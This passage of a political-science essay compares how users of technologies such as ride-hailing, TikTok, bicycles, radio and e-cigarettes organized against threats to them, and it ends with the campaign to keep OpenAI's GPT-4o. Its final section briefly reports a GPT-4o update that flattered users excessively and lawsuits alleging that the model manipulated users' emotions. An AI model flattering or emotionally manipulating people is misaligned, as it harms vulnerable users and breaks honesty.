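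When suppliers were the ones shutting games down, players had no rich patron, and each shutdown affected only the people who owned that game. Someone who had paid $60 for it years earlier had little to gain from a political campaign, and players of other games might not hear about the loss. Publishers had been switching off online games since the 2000s, so Truman's theory of threats can't explain by itself why a campaign appeared in 2024. Salisbury's theory of organizers fits better, because Scott had an audience and a long-standing interest in the subject, and he was willing to work on it for more than a year.

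Players' online connections to one another may have helped them politically less than one would expect. The National Rifle Association could call on members who had joined for competitions and companionship. Players already find opponents and friends through games or chat services, so a players' association has little companionship to add. Players can spread a petition very easily online, but they still need money to hire a lobbyist in Sacramento.

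Many people play video games without thinking of themselves as gamers. Those who do see themselves that way may care deeply about that identity, but Gamergate turned that feeling against other people in the hobby. The National Rifle Association had decades to use gun owners' identity to influence legislation, but the Entertainment Consumers Association lacked the reach and the time to do the same with gamers.

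Most players may also not mind when a game closes. They often move on to a new game long before then, and a lobby for something they have stopped using would be of little value to them. The stall in signatures fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that most players had never heard of the initiative, and the surge of June and July 2025 favors the latter. For the years before 2024, low stakes and the publishers' court victory are probably enough of an explanation.

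The campaign and the later one to keep the AI model GPT-4o both began because a supplier decided to withdraw a product. This makes the campaign's origins a closer parallel to AI than the fight over violent games.

### The five dates for players

| Event | 2006 groups | 2024 campaign | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use | 1980s | 2010s | The decade when playing became ordinary in the United States, and the decade when games that need a publisher's server did; both are estimates |
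| First user organization | 2006 | 2024 | The Entertainment Consumers Association and Stop Killing Games; the ESA ran the Voters Network, and the 2024 campaign began setting up permanent organizations only in 2026 |
| First serious threat | Early 2000s | 2000s, or 2023 for *The Crew* | Local and state limits on sales to minors; earlier shutdowns of online games prompted no comparable campaign |
| First political arm | 2006 | 2024 | Both groups sought to influence laws from the start |
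| First policy win | 2011, jointly with the industry | None by early December 2026 | *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which the trade associations brought; Ubisoft's offline modes were a company's concession |

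## Users called to action by companies

Stop Killing Games needed volunteers, YouTube videos and a year to collect its signatures in Europe. A company with an app on its customers' phones can reach all of them in one afternoon and ask them to contact a politician. Uber, the largest American ride-hailing company, did this routinely in the 2010s, as have TikTok and thousands of websites. Some of these appeals succeeded within days, but six days after TikTok's appeal, the House of Representatives voted against the company by more than five to one.

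### Platform power

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) defines platform power as the political influence of companies that control how large numbers of consumers reach goods, services or information. Officials defer to such a company because they expect its customers to be angry if a new rule makes the service worse. Platform power differs from lobbying, from donations, and from the influence a car factory has over a mayor because it can threaten to move jobs elsewhere.

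The argument starts with a company so large that people build their routines around it. Its customers must both need it and like it. People needed U.S. Steel but didn't love it, and they could do without Lego even though they love it. A politician who considers regulating a company like Amazon expects complaints and often drops the idea, so platform power can work without anyone sending a message. If a threat appears anyway, the company can contact its customers directly, decide what their protest message says, and let them send it with a tap on a screen, which removes nearly all of the cost in Olson's inequality.

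Most businesses prefer quiet talks with regulators. Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to seek public fights more often, because platforms think they can win them. When California required online retailers to collect sales tax in 2011, Amazon put millions of dollars into a campaign for a referendum, then called it off when legislators agreed to a year's delay.

The alliance between a company and its customers can break in two ways. A dispute may set customers' interests against the company's, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data from the big internet companies. The outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law that had attracted little public attention. People may also start to think as citizens instead of consumers when they judge the company. In Denmark, a union commissioned comic videos suggesting that Uber's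 drivers avoided the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017.

Customers are also of little use to a company if they can't vote for the officials it wants to influence. Most of Airbnb's guests live outside the cities that restrict short-term rentals, so mayors have regulated Airbnb more than Uber. Courts and competition authorities have less reason than mayors to fear a company's customers.

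Culpepper and Thelen chose their cases to illustrate the idea, and they acknowledge that platforms are too new for a systematic test. The theory is also hard to refute, because anyone can explain a company's defeat afterwards by saying that people had begun to think as citizens. Olson made the same complaint about Truman's theory of threats. In an experiment in Japan, reminding people that they were consumers raised their support for free trade by up to 9 percent. This gives the theory some independent support, but the experiment did not involve platforms. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, found that in New York, Madrid and Berlin, Uber often adapted to local rules while continuing to contest them.

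### Uber in New York, 2015 and 2018

In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio and the New York City Council planned to limit Uber's growth to 1 percent during a yearlong traffic study. Uber had gone from under 100 cars in the city to 25,000 in four years. On July 16, Fortune (2015) reported, it added a "de Blasio" tab to its app to show riders how long they might wait under the cap. The app also linked to a petition. On July 22, the night before the council was to vote, the city dropped the cap in return for a four-month study and more data on Uber's trips.

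Government Technology's *Uber Encourages Voting, Gets to Lawmakers via Patrons’ Mobile Phones* reports 49,239 emails to officials and 18,623 tweets. Edward Walker, a sociologist (not the Walker who surveyed interest groups), put the number of emails at only 17,000. Even the higher figure is about one email for every 170 residents.

Uber also bought television advertisements, made automated calls and gave people free rides to a rally at City Hall. Governor Andrew Cuomo was among the officials who wanted the council to wait. *NYC strikes Uber deal* (Lemire, 2015) reports that council staff still insisted the cap would have passed. The riders' messages were probably part of why the mayor gave in, but nobody can say how large a part. There is little sign that the fight reduced his support. In Quinnipiac University polls, his disapproval rose from 40 percent in May to 44 percent in early August,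 a change small enough to be chance, and his approval stayed at 44 percent (Fortune, 2015).

The council took up a cap again in 2018. Uber put another appeal in its app and phoned riders, offering to connect them to a local official so they could say "I support Uber". When one reporter declined, the caller asked whether she wanted fares to go higher, according to Fortune (2018). The council passed the cap that August. Several of the city's drivers had killed themselves in the previous months as their incomes fell, and the debate was now as much about drivers' pay as about waiting times. This shift fits Culpepper and Thelen's account of how the alliance breaks. Uber had to mobilize its riders from scratch because the first campaign had left them with no organization of their own.

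### Austin, 2016

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks, as taxi drivers already did. Uber and its rival Lyft funded a group called Ridesharing Works for Austin, which gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks to force a public vote, according to WTSP. The city certified more than 25,000 of them, enough for an election on May 7, 2016.

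Uber and Lyft spent $8.7 million and their opponents spent $132,000, according to Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball*. The companies texted customers, offered free rides to the polls and threatened to leave Austin if they lost. They lost by 48,673 votes to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune's *Austin's Proposition 1 Defeated* (2016). The companies spent about $226 for each vote on their side, while their opponents spent less than $3. The companies also received far fewer votes than their petition had signatures, though some signers may not have been eligible to vote.

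Opponents said the election was about whether corporations should write their own rules. Uber's campaign may have helped them. Days before the vote, a customer sued Uber over its automated text messages. Entrepreneur reported that in a later survey by the firm Kickstand, nearly 30 percent of respondents said Uber's aggressive campaign had made them more likely to vote against the proposition. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of why they voted as they did.

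Uber and Lyft stopped service two days after the vote, but riders needed them less than the companies had assumed. Two weeks after the election, two local technology executives announced a nonprofit called RideAustin, which was offering rides a month later, MIT Technology Review reported. A company's threat to withdraw is much weaker once customers can get a similar service elsewhere.

Uber and Lyft got what they wanted from the state legislature instead. On May 29, 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that overrode local rules for ride-hailing across Texas. More than 40 states had similar laws by then, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Fare, one of the local services, responded by emailing its customers to ask them to stay when Uber and Lyft came back.

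### California's Proposition 22

A California law of September 2019 could have made ride-hailing and delivery drivers employees, entitled to benefits that independent contractors don't get. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot to keep their drivers as contractors with some new benefits, including minimum earnings. Supporters reported $202.9 million in contributions and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020). The campaign was the most expensive for a ballot measure in the state's history.

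Riders who opened Uber's app that autumn met a pop-up about the measure before they could order a car. Uber changed the button to read "continue to ride" to avoid confusion, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. DoorDash required drivers to deliver food in bags printed with "Yes on 22". A group of drivers sued Uber over the messages in the drivers' version of the app, calling the messages illegal political coercion. Uber called the suit "absurd", according to Engadget's *California Uber drivers sue company over Prop 22 app notifications*.

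Voters approved the measure by 58 percent to 42. The companies spent about $20 for each yes vote, less than a tenth of what they had spent per vote in Austin. Three things had changed since Austin. The companies had packaged the measure with benefits for drivers, so voters could support it without feeling unfair to drivers. Uber had also threatened to leave the whole state, where a local nonprofit could not have filled the gap so easily. And far more people vote in a presidential election than in a city election in May, including many who had not followed the dispute. No one can tell how many votes the pop-ups changed, because the same people also saw the companies' television advertisements.

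California's Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in July 2024. Riders had won the vote as individuals, and no riders' organization came out of the campaign. The drivers who opposed the measure did have an organization, Rideshare Drivers United, which later sued Uber for allegedly breaking the terms of Proposition 22 and said it represented more than 20,000 drivers, according to JURIST's *California ride-share driver group sues Uber*. Olson's argument explains the difference, since a driver's income depended on the outcome and a rider stood to lose only a few dollars a trip.

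### TikTok's appeal to call Congress

On March 5, 2024, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app, TikTok, or lose access to American app stores. They feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. TikTok said it had 170 million American users.

Two days later TikTok showed many of those users a full-screen message warning that Congress was planning a total ban. It asked for a postal code and offered to call the user's representative. So many people called that some offices turned off their phones. Staff reported that many of the callers were teenagers, some of whom didn't seem to know why they were calling, and a few threatened to harm themselves. That same day the committee handling the bill approved it 50 to 0. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who had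 introduced it, cited the calls as proof that a company under a foreign adversary's control could interfere in American lawmaking.

The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 to 65. A revised version became law on April 24 as part of a foreign aid package. Eight TikTok creators sued to block it, but TikTok paid their legal costs, and no lasting organization of users followed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

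Culpepper and Thelen had identified privacy as the weak point of companies that trade in information, and politicians can make few clearer appeals to citizens than national security. TikTok still seems to have had some platform power, even though its appeal to users failed. The app went dark for about half a day that January. President Trump had tried to ban it in 2020, but he had since credited it with helping him win young voters, and he repeatedly put off enforcing the law. The app stayed available until a new joint venture took over its American business in January 2026. Politicians were willing to vote for a sale but much less willing to be blamed for a shutdown, which is close to what the theory predicts.

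### The web blackout of 2012

Congress had reacted very differently twelve years earlier. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music. Film studios and record companies supported the bills. Internet companies feared the cost of policing what their users posted, and many users feared that whole sites would disappear.

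On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia closed for 24 hours to protest two online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, and showed visitors how to contact their representatives. About 1,800 of its volunteer editors had taken part in the discussion that led to the decision. The forum site Reddit closed for 12 hours, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected 7 million signatures. The number of declared opponents in Congress rose from 31 to 101 in a day, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. On January 20 the leaders in charge of the bills postponed both indefinitely, and neither came back.

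The bills were already in trouble before the blackout. The White House had criticized them four days earlier, and their sponsors had begun to drop the most disputed provision, which would have made internet providers block sites. Even so, the addition of 70 opponents in a day was a much sharper change than anything Uber or TikTok achieved in Congress or a city council.

Companies only partly led this mobilization. Google had money at stake, but Wikipedia is a nonprofit and its volunteers made their own decision. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that activists founded in 2011, helped coordinate the protest. In 2021 it joined the fight over the crypto broker rule. It has a staff and a mailing list but depends largely on donors, so it is more like the citizen groups in the 1980 survey than the National Rifle Association.

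### Speed and durability

| Episode | From appeal to result | Result | What lasted among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | 6 days | City dropped the cap, then imposed one in 2018 | Nothing |
| Austin, 2016 | About five months from the start of the petition | Companies lost, then won in the state legislature in 2017 | No riders' organization |
| California, 2020 | About a month from the pop-ups to the vote | Companies won | No riders' organization; a drivers' group on the other side |
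| TikTok, 2024 | 6 days | House passed the bill | Nothing |
| Web blackout, 2012 | 2 days | Congress dropped both bills | Fight for the Future, which predated the blackout |

Ride-hailing came into mass use around 2015 and TikTok around 2020. Neither group of users has a known date for a first organization or political arm, and the policy wins in both cases were the companies'.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes Uber as a surrogate for its customers, who have no independent power and depend on the company to represent them. The appeals themselves are part of the reason, since someone who taps a button in Uber's app sends a message to city hall without meeting any other rider. The company keeps the list of names, so riders can't use it to call a meeting or choose a leader. Uber also has little reason to build a riders' association, which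 might next complain about fares. Coinbase did turn its appeals into a standing organization, Stand With Crypto, but it expected to need its customers' help in lobbying Congress for years.

### How officials weigh prompted messages

Some officials accept these messages as sincere. Melissa McKinlay, a commissioner in Palm Beach County, Florida, told Bloomberg in 2015 that her office had received more emails and calls from Uber's users than on any other issue. She called it "really a grass-roots effort", and the county did not adopt the tougher rules on insurance and background checks that Uber opposed. San Jose's council also backed away from fingerprinting drivers after Uber asked riders to write in. Edward Walker considers such campaigns an imitation of grassroots politics, because the company directs them for its own benefit. McKinlay and Walker can both be right, since a rider who wrote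 because Uber asked may still be angry enough to vote against a commissioner.

Regulators can be less forgiving, since a regulator who asks for reasons learns little from many copies of the same letter. In 2015 Facebook offered Indians free access to a small set of websites through a service called Free Basics, and urged its users to support the plan in a public consultation. Culpepper and Thelen recount that India's telecommunications regulator objected to the "templated" replies, which didn't answer its questions. The regulator accused Facebook of acting as its users' self-appointed spokesman and reducing the consultation to an "orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016 it ruled against Free Basics.

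Congressional staff also give less weight to form messages. In a 2010 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, nearly nine in ten staff members said an individually written email would have some influence on an undecided legislator, but only about half said the same of a form email. These are staff members' own accounts, and offices may like to think they reward effort. But half is a substantial share, so prompted messages retain some influence.

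Wikipedia and Google prompted their users to contact Congress in 2012 as openly as TikTok did in 2024, so prompting alone can't explain why Congress gave way only the first time. In 2012 the messages came through many unrelated sites, including one run by a nonprofit, so legislators could back down without appearing to give in to one company. A single company prompted the 2024 calls, which often came from people too young to vote and demonstrated the influence over Americans that worried the bill's sponsors.

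## A wider sample, including users who never organized

Gun owners, crypto holders, repair shops, game players and app users all made news by fighting over laws. Choosing the technologies first, and then looking at what their users did, gives a fairer list because it avoids selecting cases by their outcome.

### The entry rule

The list includes any consumer technology that reached mass use or a hobby following of at least 100,000 people in one country. It also covers each technology's early years, because some groups organized while their hobby was still tiny.

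A user lobby counts as lasting if it was politically active for at least five years. Consumer and digital rights groups that took up the technology along with many other causes don't count. A lobby that suppliers ran in users' name is coded as doubtful.

The list still overrepresents organized users, because lobbies leave archives and attract historians. Pocket calculators, digital cameras, DVD players and hundreds of other products would also meet the entry rule, and most would probably be further cases in which users formed no lobby.

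### Cyclists and early motorists

American cyclists met resistance almost as soon as high-wheeled bicycles appeared in the late 1870s. Smithsonian magazine's *American Drivers Have Bicyclists to Thank for a Smooth Ride to Work* reports that police chased riders off city streets, and that three cyclists went to jail in 1881 for defying a ban on riding in New York's Central Park. In May 1880, delegates from 31 clubs founded the League of American Wheelmen, which lobbied against such restrictions. In 1890 a Kansas court gave bicycles the same rights on the road as other vehicles.

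The League also regulated races, published road books and arranged discounts at hotels. Bicycle makers supported it because they expected better roads to sell more bicycles. Albert Pope, the largest maker, printed a petition for a federal road department and asked cyclists to collect signatures, and they gathered 150,000.

Farmers were the main opponents. *A peaceful campaign of progress and reform* (Weingroff, 1993) says they did not want to pay taxes so that city "peacocks" could enjoy themselves on bicycles. A bill for a national highway commission failed in the House, but in March 1893 Congress approved $10,000 for an office to study roads. It opened that October in two attic rooms with a staff of two. According to *Bike Battles* (Longhurst, 2015), the League lobbied for the office's budget, and the office supported the League in return. In 1898 the League won a New York law under which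 the state would pay half the cost of building roads.

Some cyclists wanted separate paths beside the roads instead, and Longhurst shows that these were hard to pay for. When clubs built paths with donations, riders who had given nothing used them too. Several states tried taxing every bicycle owner, but opponents objected to charging all cyclists for paths that only some would use, and courts in Oregon, Washington and Pennsylvania struck down the taxes. New York's law of 1899 instead required only people who rode on the paths to buy a tag, for at least 50 cents a year. The tag worked as a selective benefit, and one county had 150 miles of path by 1900, but the movement had faded by 1905. The League had opposed early path bills because it feared that drivers would tell cyclists to keep off the good roads.

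The League asked members to report unsuitable applicants, and in 1894 it voted to admit only white people. Longhurst argues that cyclists' reputation as a rich elite made it harder to present their demands as good for everyone.

Membership peaked at about 103,000 in 1898 and fell below 9,000 by 1902, when the League dissolved. The bicycle craze had ended, and bicycle makers could no longer afford to support the League. Its success may also have made it less necessary, since the federal office took over as the chief lobbyist for good roads, according to *The League of American Wheelmen and Hartford’s Albert Pope*. Enthusiasts later revived the League, and the present organization, which dates from 1965, lobbies in Washington.

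Motorists organized while cars were still rare, about two decades before they reached mass use in the 1920s. Wealthy New Yorkers founded the Automobile Club of America in 1899, the year the city first let cars into Central Park, and local clubs formed the American Automobile Association (AAA) in 1902. States and cities were already setting low speed limits.

AAA's dues paid for lobbying and later for maps and help with breakdowns, so AAA fits Olson's by-product theory at least as well as the National Rifle Association does. It campaigned for better roads, and in 1916 Congress authorized $75 million in federal road aid over five years. Motorists deserve at most part of the credit, because state highway officials had proposed the original bill. AAA still lobbies and has tens of millions of members.

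### Two kinds of radio user

Amateur radio operators and citizens' band (CB) users are useful to compare because they had the same American regulators, but only the amateurs built a lobby.

Amateur radio operators faced their first threat in 1910, when a Senate bill would have driven most of them off the air. A New York club of teenage operators sent its president to testify against it, and the bill failed. The Radio Act of 1912 required amateurs to get licenses and confined them to short wavelengths that most experts considered useless. The inventor Hiram Percy Maxim and a younger enthusiast, Clarence Tuska, founded the American Radio Relay League in 1914, mainly to pass messages across the country from station to station.

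The federal government closed amateur stations during the First World War, and in 1918 a bill in Congress would have put radio under the Navy's control. The Relay League asked its members to write to Congress, the bill failed, and amateurs were back on the air in 1919. The League is now more than 110 years old and has well over 100,000 members, a monthly magazine, about 120 staff and a yearly budget of around $14 million.

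CB was far more popular. In 1977, 14 million Americans held CB licenses and perhaps 6 million more used the radios without one. Some users illegally attached amplifiers, which interfered with their neighbors' televisions, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted the sale of amplifiers. Amateurs used similar equipment lawfully, and the Relay League took the FCC to court over the rules.

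CB users had many local clubs and a national group, REACT, founded in 1962, whose volunteers listened for emergency calls. None of these became a lobby comparable to the amateurs'. CB users may not have needed one, because the FCC was making their hobby easier. It added channels in 1977 and abolished the license in 1983, by which time the craze had passed. Amateurs also had more invested in their hobby, since they had to pass an examination and many built their own equipment, while a CB user could buy a set and start talking.

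In Britain, where CB radio was illegal, enthusiasts formed the Citizens' Band Association and other groups, held rallies and smuggled in American sets. The government legalized CB in November 1981. With little left to demand, the campaigners did not turn their campaign into a lasting lobby.

### Video recorders and satellite dishes

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in November 1975. The film studios Universal and Disney sued the company, its retailers and one owner for copyright infringement. Sony won at trial, but on October 19, 1981, an appeals court ruled that recording television programs at home broke the law. Goodale (1982), in *Congress and Revolution In Communication*, noted that millions of owners were, in theory, liable for damages.

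Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse the ruling within two days. The studios instead supported a royalty that manufacturers would pay on every recorder and blank tape. Wallace (1984), in *Copyright Law*, reports that neither side wanted to forbid home taping, so the dispute was about money. The studios' chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, suggested $25 a machine and 25 cents a tape, according to The Harvard Crimson. If manufacturers passed on the whole royalty, someone who bought a recorder and 20 tapes would pay an extra $30. The industry would have paid about $57 million in 1982.

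Olson would expect companies with stakes like these to do the organizing, and they largely did. Goodale describes the Home Recording Rights Coalition as a group of manufacturers, retailers and other interested parties that ran a huge grassroots lobbying campaign. Its spokesman was a former chairman of the FCC. But Schwartz told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the coalition began when leaders of the Consumer Federation of America contacted Sony and the electronics industry's trade group. Both accounts could be true, since a consumer group may have suggested an alliance that companies then paid for. By 2005 the industry clearly had control. In *Protecting Copyright and Innovation in a Post-Grokster World*, Shapiro (2005) testified as both the coalition's chairman and the chief executive of the electronics trade association. TV Technology's *CE arm challenges RIAA on fair use* calls the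 coalition an arm of that association.

The coalition got what it wanted on video. Congress never passed the royalty, and on January 17, 1984, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that recording a program to watch later was legal. Sony won the court case, but the coalition can reasonably claim part of the credit for the outcome in Congress. The country had only about 3 million recorders at the time of the appeals court ruling, so the fight took place before most eventual owners had bought one. Congress did, however, put a royalty on digital audio recorders in 1992.

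Owners of satellite dishes had more money at stake. In the early 1980s, people with large backyard dishes could watch HBO and other cable channels for free. Hobbyists helped start their lobby, the Society for Private and Commercial Earth Stations, in 1980, but it mainly represented the companies that made and sold the equipment. In 1984 Congress made it legal to receive unscrambled signals at home but allowed the channels to scramble them.

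HBO began scrambling its signal full time in January 1986 and asked dish owners to pay $12.95 a month, plus $395 for a descrambler. That April, John MacDougall, a dish dealer who also worked at a satellite transmission station, jammed HBO for four and a half minutes with a message complaining about the price. Congress did not stop the scrambling. In December 1986 the society merged into what is now the Satellite Broadcasting and Communications Association, which represents satellite television companies. A 1988 law made it easier for satellite companies to sell network programs to rural homes, which helped both owners and suppliers.

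### File-sharers and vapers

Sweden made it illegal to download copyrighted music and films without permission in July 2005. On January 1, 2006, an entrepreneur named Rick Falkvinge founded the Pirate Party to reform copyright and patent law. The party relied on volunteers and small donations, and it won less than 1 percent of the vote in that year's general election. In April 2009, a court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site, to prison. The party's membership then grew rapidly, and its youth wing soon became the largest in Sweden, with more than 22,000 members.

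In June 2009 the Pirate Party won 7.1 percent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament, or 225,915 votes, which gave it one seat and later a second. It lost both in 2014 and had only 1,884 members by March 2020, though it still exists. Its best claim to a policy win is the European Parliament's 2012 rejection of an international anti-counterfeiting treaty, but mass protests in Poland and elsewhere contributed at least as much. Meanwhile, paid streaming services had given many people a legal and convenient way to get music and films.

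File-sharers in the United States never formed a comparable organization, although they faced a more direct threat. Record companies took legal action against more than 30,000 people from 2003 on. The electoral system may be part of the reason they didn't organize, because a party with 7 percent of the vote would almost never win a seat in Congress. But they didn't form an ordinary lobby either, which the electoral system would not have prevented.

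E-cigarette users have created many small organizations. The Consumer Advocates for Smoke-free Alternatives Association formed in the United States in 2009, when federal regulators were blocking e-cigarette imports. *Peering through the mist*, a review of vapor chemistry that the association paid for, describes it as an all-volunteer group that runs on donations. In 2010 a federal appeals court stopped regulators from treating most e-cigarettes as unapproved drugs, but e-cigarette companies had brought that case.

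Vapers sent thousands of emails to members of the European Parliament while it considered a law that could have classified e-cigarettes as medical products. The final law, passed in 2014, let shops keep selling them as consumer goods. One organizer credits the emails for this, but the e-cigarette industry lobbied for the same result.

*Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* (Jerzyński, Harding and Stimson, 2023) found 67 such groups worldwide, 13 of which had already stopped operating. Of the 52 that answered its questionnaire, 36 had started in 2016 or later. Only seven had paid staff, and their 13 employees worked a total of 158 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees. The 52 groups had a combined income of $309,810 in their last full year, and one group received more than half of it. There were about 82 million vapers worldwide,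 so the combined income was less than half a cent per vaper.

None of the groups reported taking money from tobacco or drug companies, though three had donations from vaping companies. These are the groups' own answers, and the researchers work for an organization that promotes vaping as a safer alternative to smoking. Other evidence is less clear. *Discourses on smoke-free policies on Dutch Twitter* found consumer groups in the same online network as accounts that appeared to belong to tobacco lobbyists, which shows contact but not payment. *An Analysis of Arguments Advanced via Twitter in an Advocacy Campaign* found that very few tweets about World Vape Day in 2020 advertised particular products. Most attacked opponents of vaping or told personal stories about giving up smoking.

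The personal stories help explain why vapers organized with so little money. Many of the founders believe vaping saved their lives, so they would lose much more than a device if it were banned.

### Users who built no lasting lobby

**Smartphones.** In October 2012 the Librarian of Congress, who decides on exceptions to part of US copyright law, ended the exception that let people unlock a newly bought phone to use it with another carrier. The entrepreneur Sina Khanifar started a White House petition that drew 114,000 signatures, and in 2014 Congress made unlocking legal again. Phone owners got this law in under two years without building a standing organization. The repair businesses' campaign later took up some of their other complaints.

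**Social media.** After users protested against new terms of service in 2009, Facebook let them vote on changes to its policies. A vote bound the company only if 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on a plan to abolish the votes, and 88 percent of them opposed it. Turnout was below 0.1 percent of Facebook's billion users, so the company went ahead.

Governments have since threatened to ban whole services, as the US did with TikTok. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, but they were too young to vote. The closest thing to a user lobby is noyb, a privacy group that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded in 2017 after years of legal action against Facebook. It has thousands of supporters, but it mostly files legal complaints, and it targets many kinds of company.

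**E-readers.** In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of two George Orwell novels from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to sell them. It refunded the buyers and apologized. Amazon also let publishers switch off the Kindle's ability to read books aloud that year. Organizations of blind people and others who have trouble reading print formed the Reading Rights Coalition and picketed the Authors Guild, which had objected to the feature. These readers had much more to lose than other Kindle owners, and they were already organized. The Free Software Foundation also campaigned against locks on e-books, but no lasting lobby for e-reader owners followed.

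**Smart speakers and microwave ovens.** Google removed some volume controls from its speakers in 2022 after losing a patent case, and Amazon ended a privacy setting on certain speakers in 2025. Both changes annoyed owners, but neither took away much of what the speakers could do. Lawmakers' proposals mostly aimed to protect owners from being recorded. Microwave ovens had to meet safety standards from 1971, but no one seriously tried to take them away. Neither group of users seems to have formed even a small lobby.

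**3D printers.** A 2023 New York bill would have required a criminal background check for anyone buying a printer that could make a gun. Later proposals in other states would require manufacturers to block the printing of gun parts. Hobbyists have many clubs and online forums, and they protested loudly in 2025 when the manufacturer Bambu Lab announced limits on outside software, which led the company to partly back down. A digital rights group, Public Knowledge, had earlier won a copyright exception that helped owners use other companies' printing materials. The lack of a user lobby is weak evidence so far, because the first serious threat came only three years ago.

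**Incandescent light bulbs.** A 2007 US law set efficiency standards that most ordinary bulbs could not meet. Many people disliked the replacements, and in 2011 a majority of the House voted to repeal the standards, but the bill failed because its supporters had chosen a procedure that required two-thirds. Congress then withheld money for enforcement. Politicians and conservative groups led these efforts without a lasting organization of bulb users behind them. New rules ended most sales in 2023, by which time cheap LED bulbs had become a good substitute.

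### The cases compared

A question mark means the coding is uncertain. For users with no lobby, the last column gives the time since the first serious threat.

| Technology | Serious threat | Lasting user lobby | Years from threat to political arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles (US) | Yes, late 1870s | Yes | Under 5 |
| Cars (US) | Yes, about 1899? | Yes | 0 to 3? |
| Amateur radio (US) | Yes, 1910 | Yes | 0, or 8 for the Relay League? |
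| Home video recorders (US) | Yes, 1981 | Supplier-led? | 0 |
| Satellite dishes (US) | Yes, 1986 | Supplier-led? | Lobby came first |
| File-sharing (Sweden) | Yes, 2005 | Yes | Under 1 |
| E-cigarettes (US) | Yes, 2009 | Yes | Under 1 |
| CB radio (US) | No? | No | Does not apply |
| Smartphones (US) | Yes, 2012 | No | None after 14 |
| Social media (US) | Yes, 2020 | No? | None after 6 |
| E-readers (US) | Yes, 2009? | No | None after 17 |
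| Smart speakers (US) | No? | No | Does not apply |
| Microwave ovens (US) | No | No | Does not apply |
| 3D printers (US) | Yes, 2023 | No, but early | None after 3 |
| Incandescent bulbs (US) | Yes, 2007 | No | None by the end of most sales in 2023 |

Five of the 15 technologies have a clear user lobby and eight have none. The other two, video and satellite, depend on how one treats suppliers, and counting their lobbies as the users' own would raise the total to seven. The count also depends on the choice of country. Choosing Sweden for file-sharing because of its Pirate Party goes against the intent of the entry rule, and using the United States instead would lower the five to four.

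## AI users who have organized so far

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had 800 to 900 million weekly users by early 2026. Pew Research Center found that 14 percent of American adults had tried it by March 2023 and 34 percent by early 2025. That 34 percent is about 90 million people, slightly more than the number of American adults who own guns.

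AI users have no equivalent of the National Rifle Association, or even of Stand With Crypto. Their closest thing to a movement has been a campaign to save one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which has put most of its effort into persuading OpenAI.

### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people liked its warm, chatty style. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter users excessively. That same month, a user started a Change.org petition to keep GPT-4o available.

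On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. This was still the only victory of the campaign to keep GPT-4o by October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位).

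In late September, users also complained that ChatGPT was moving emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this, called it a safety measure and kept doing it. Meanwhile, families were suing the company, and seven lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, though Altman had said in October that there were no plans to do so. It said newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention the lawsuits. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its schedule.

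OpenAI had less to lose from removing the model in February than in August. In August, many people were still using it, and the removal was easy to reverse. By February, most of them had moved to newer models, so the company could expect fewer cancellations.

### Signatures, protests and cancellations

The petition to bring back GPT-4o had about 13,000 signatures on February 2, 2026, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. By the middle of the month it had 21,900, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. Over the next eight months it gained only about 2,000 more.

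Press reports estimated that some 800,000 people were still using GPT-4o, a figure the news digest TinyFish repeated on the day of the retirement. The petition's 21,900 signatures would equal 2.7 percent of that number. But the estimate applies OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent to roughly 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI's figure was the share of users who chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used 100 million daily users instead and got 100,000 people, which would raise the petition's share to 22 percent. A daily percentage should be applied to a daily count, but 100 million seems low for a service with eight times as many weekly users.

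Both calculations also assume that each signature came from a different person who still used the model. Some signed in 2025 and may have stopped using it since.

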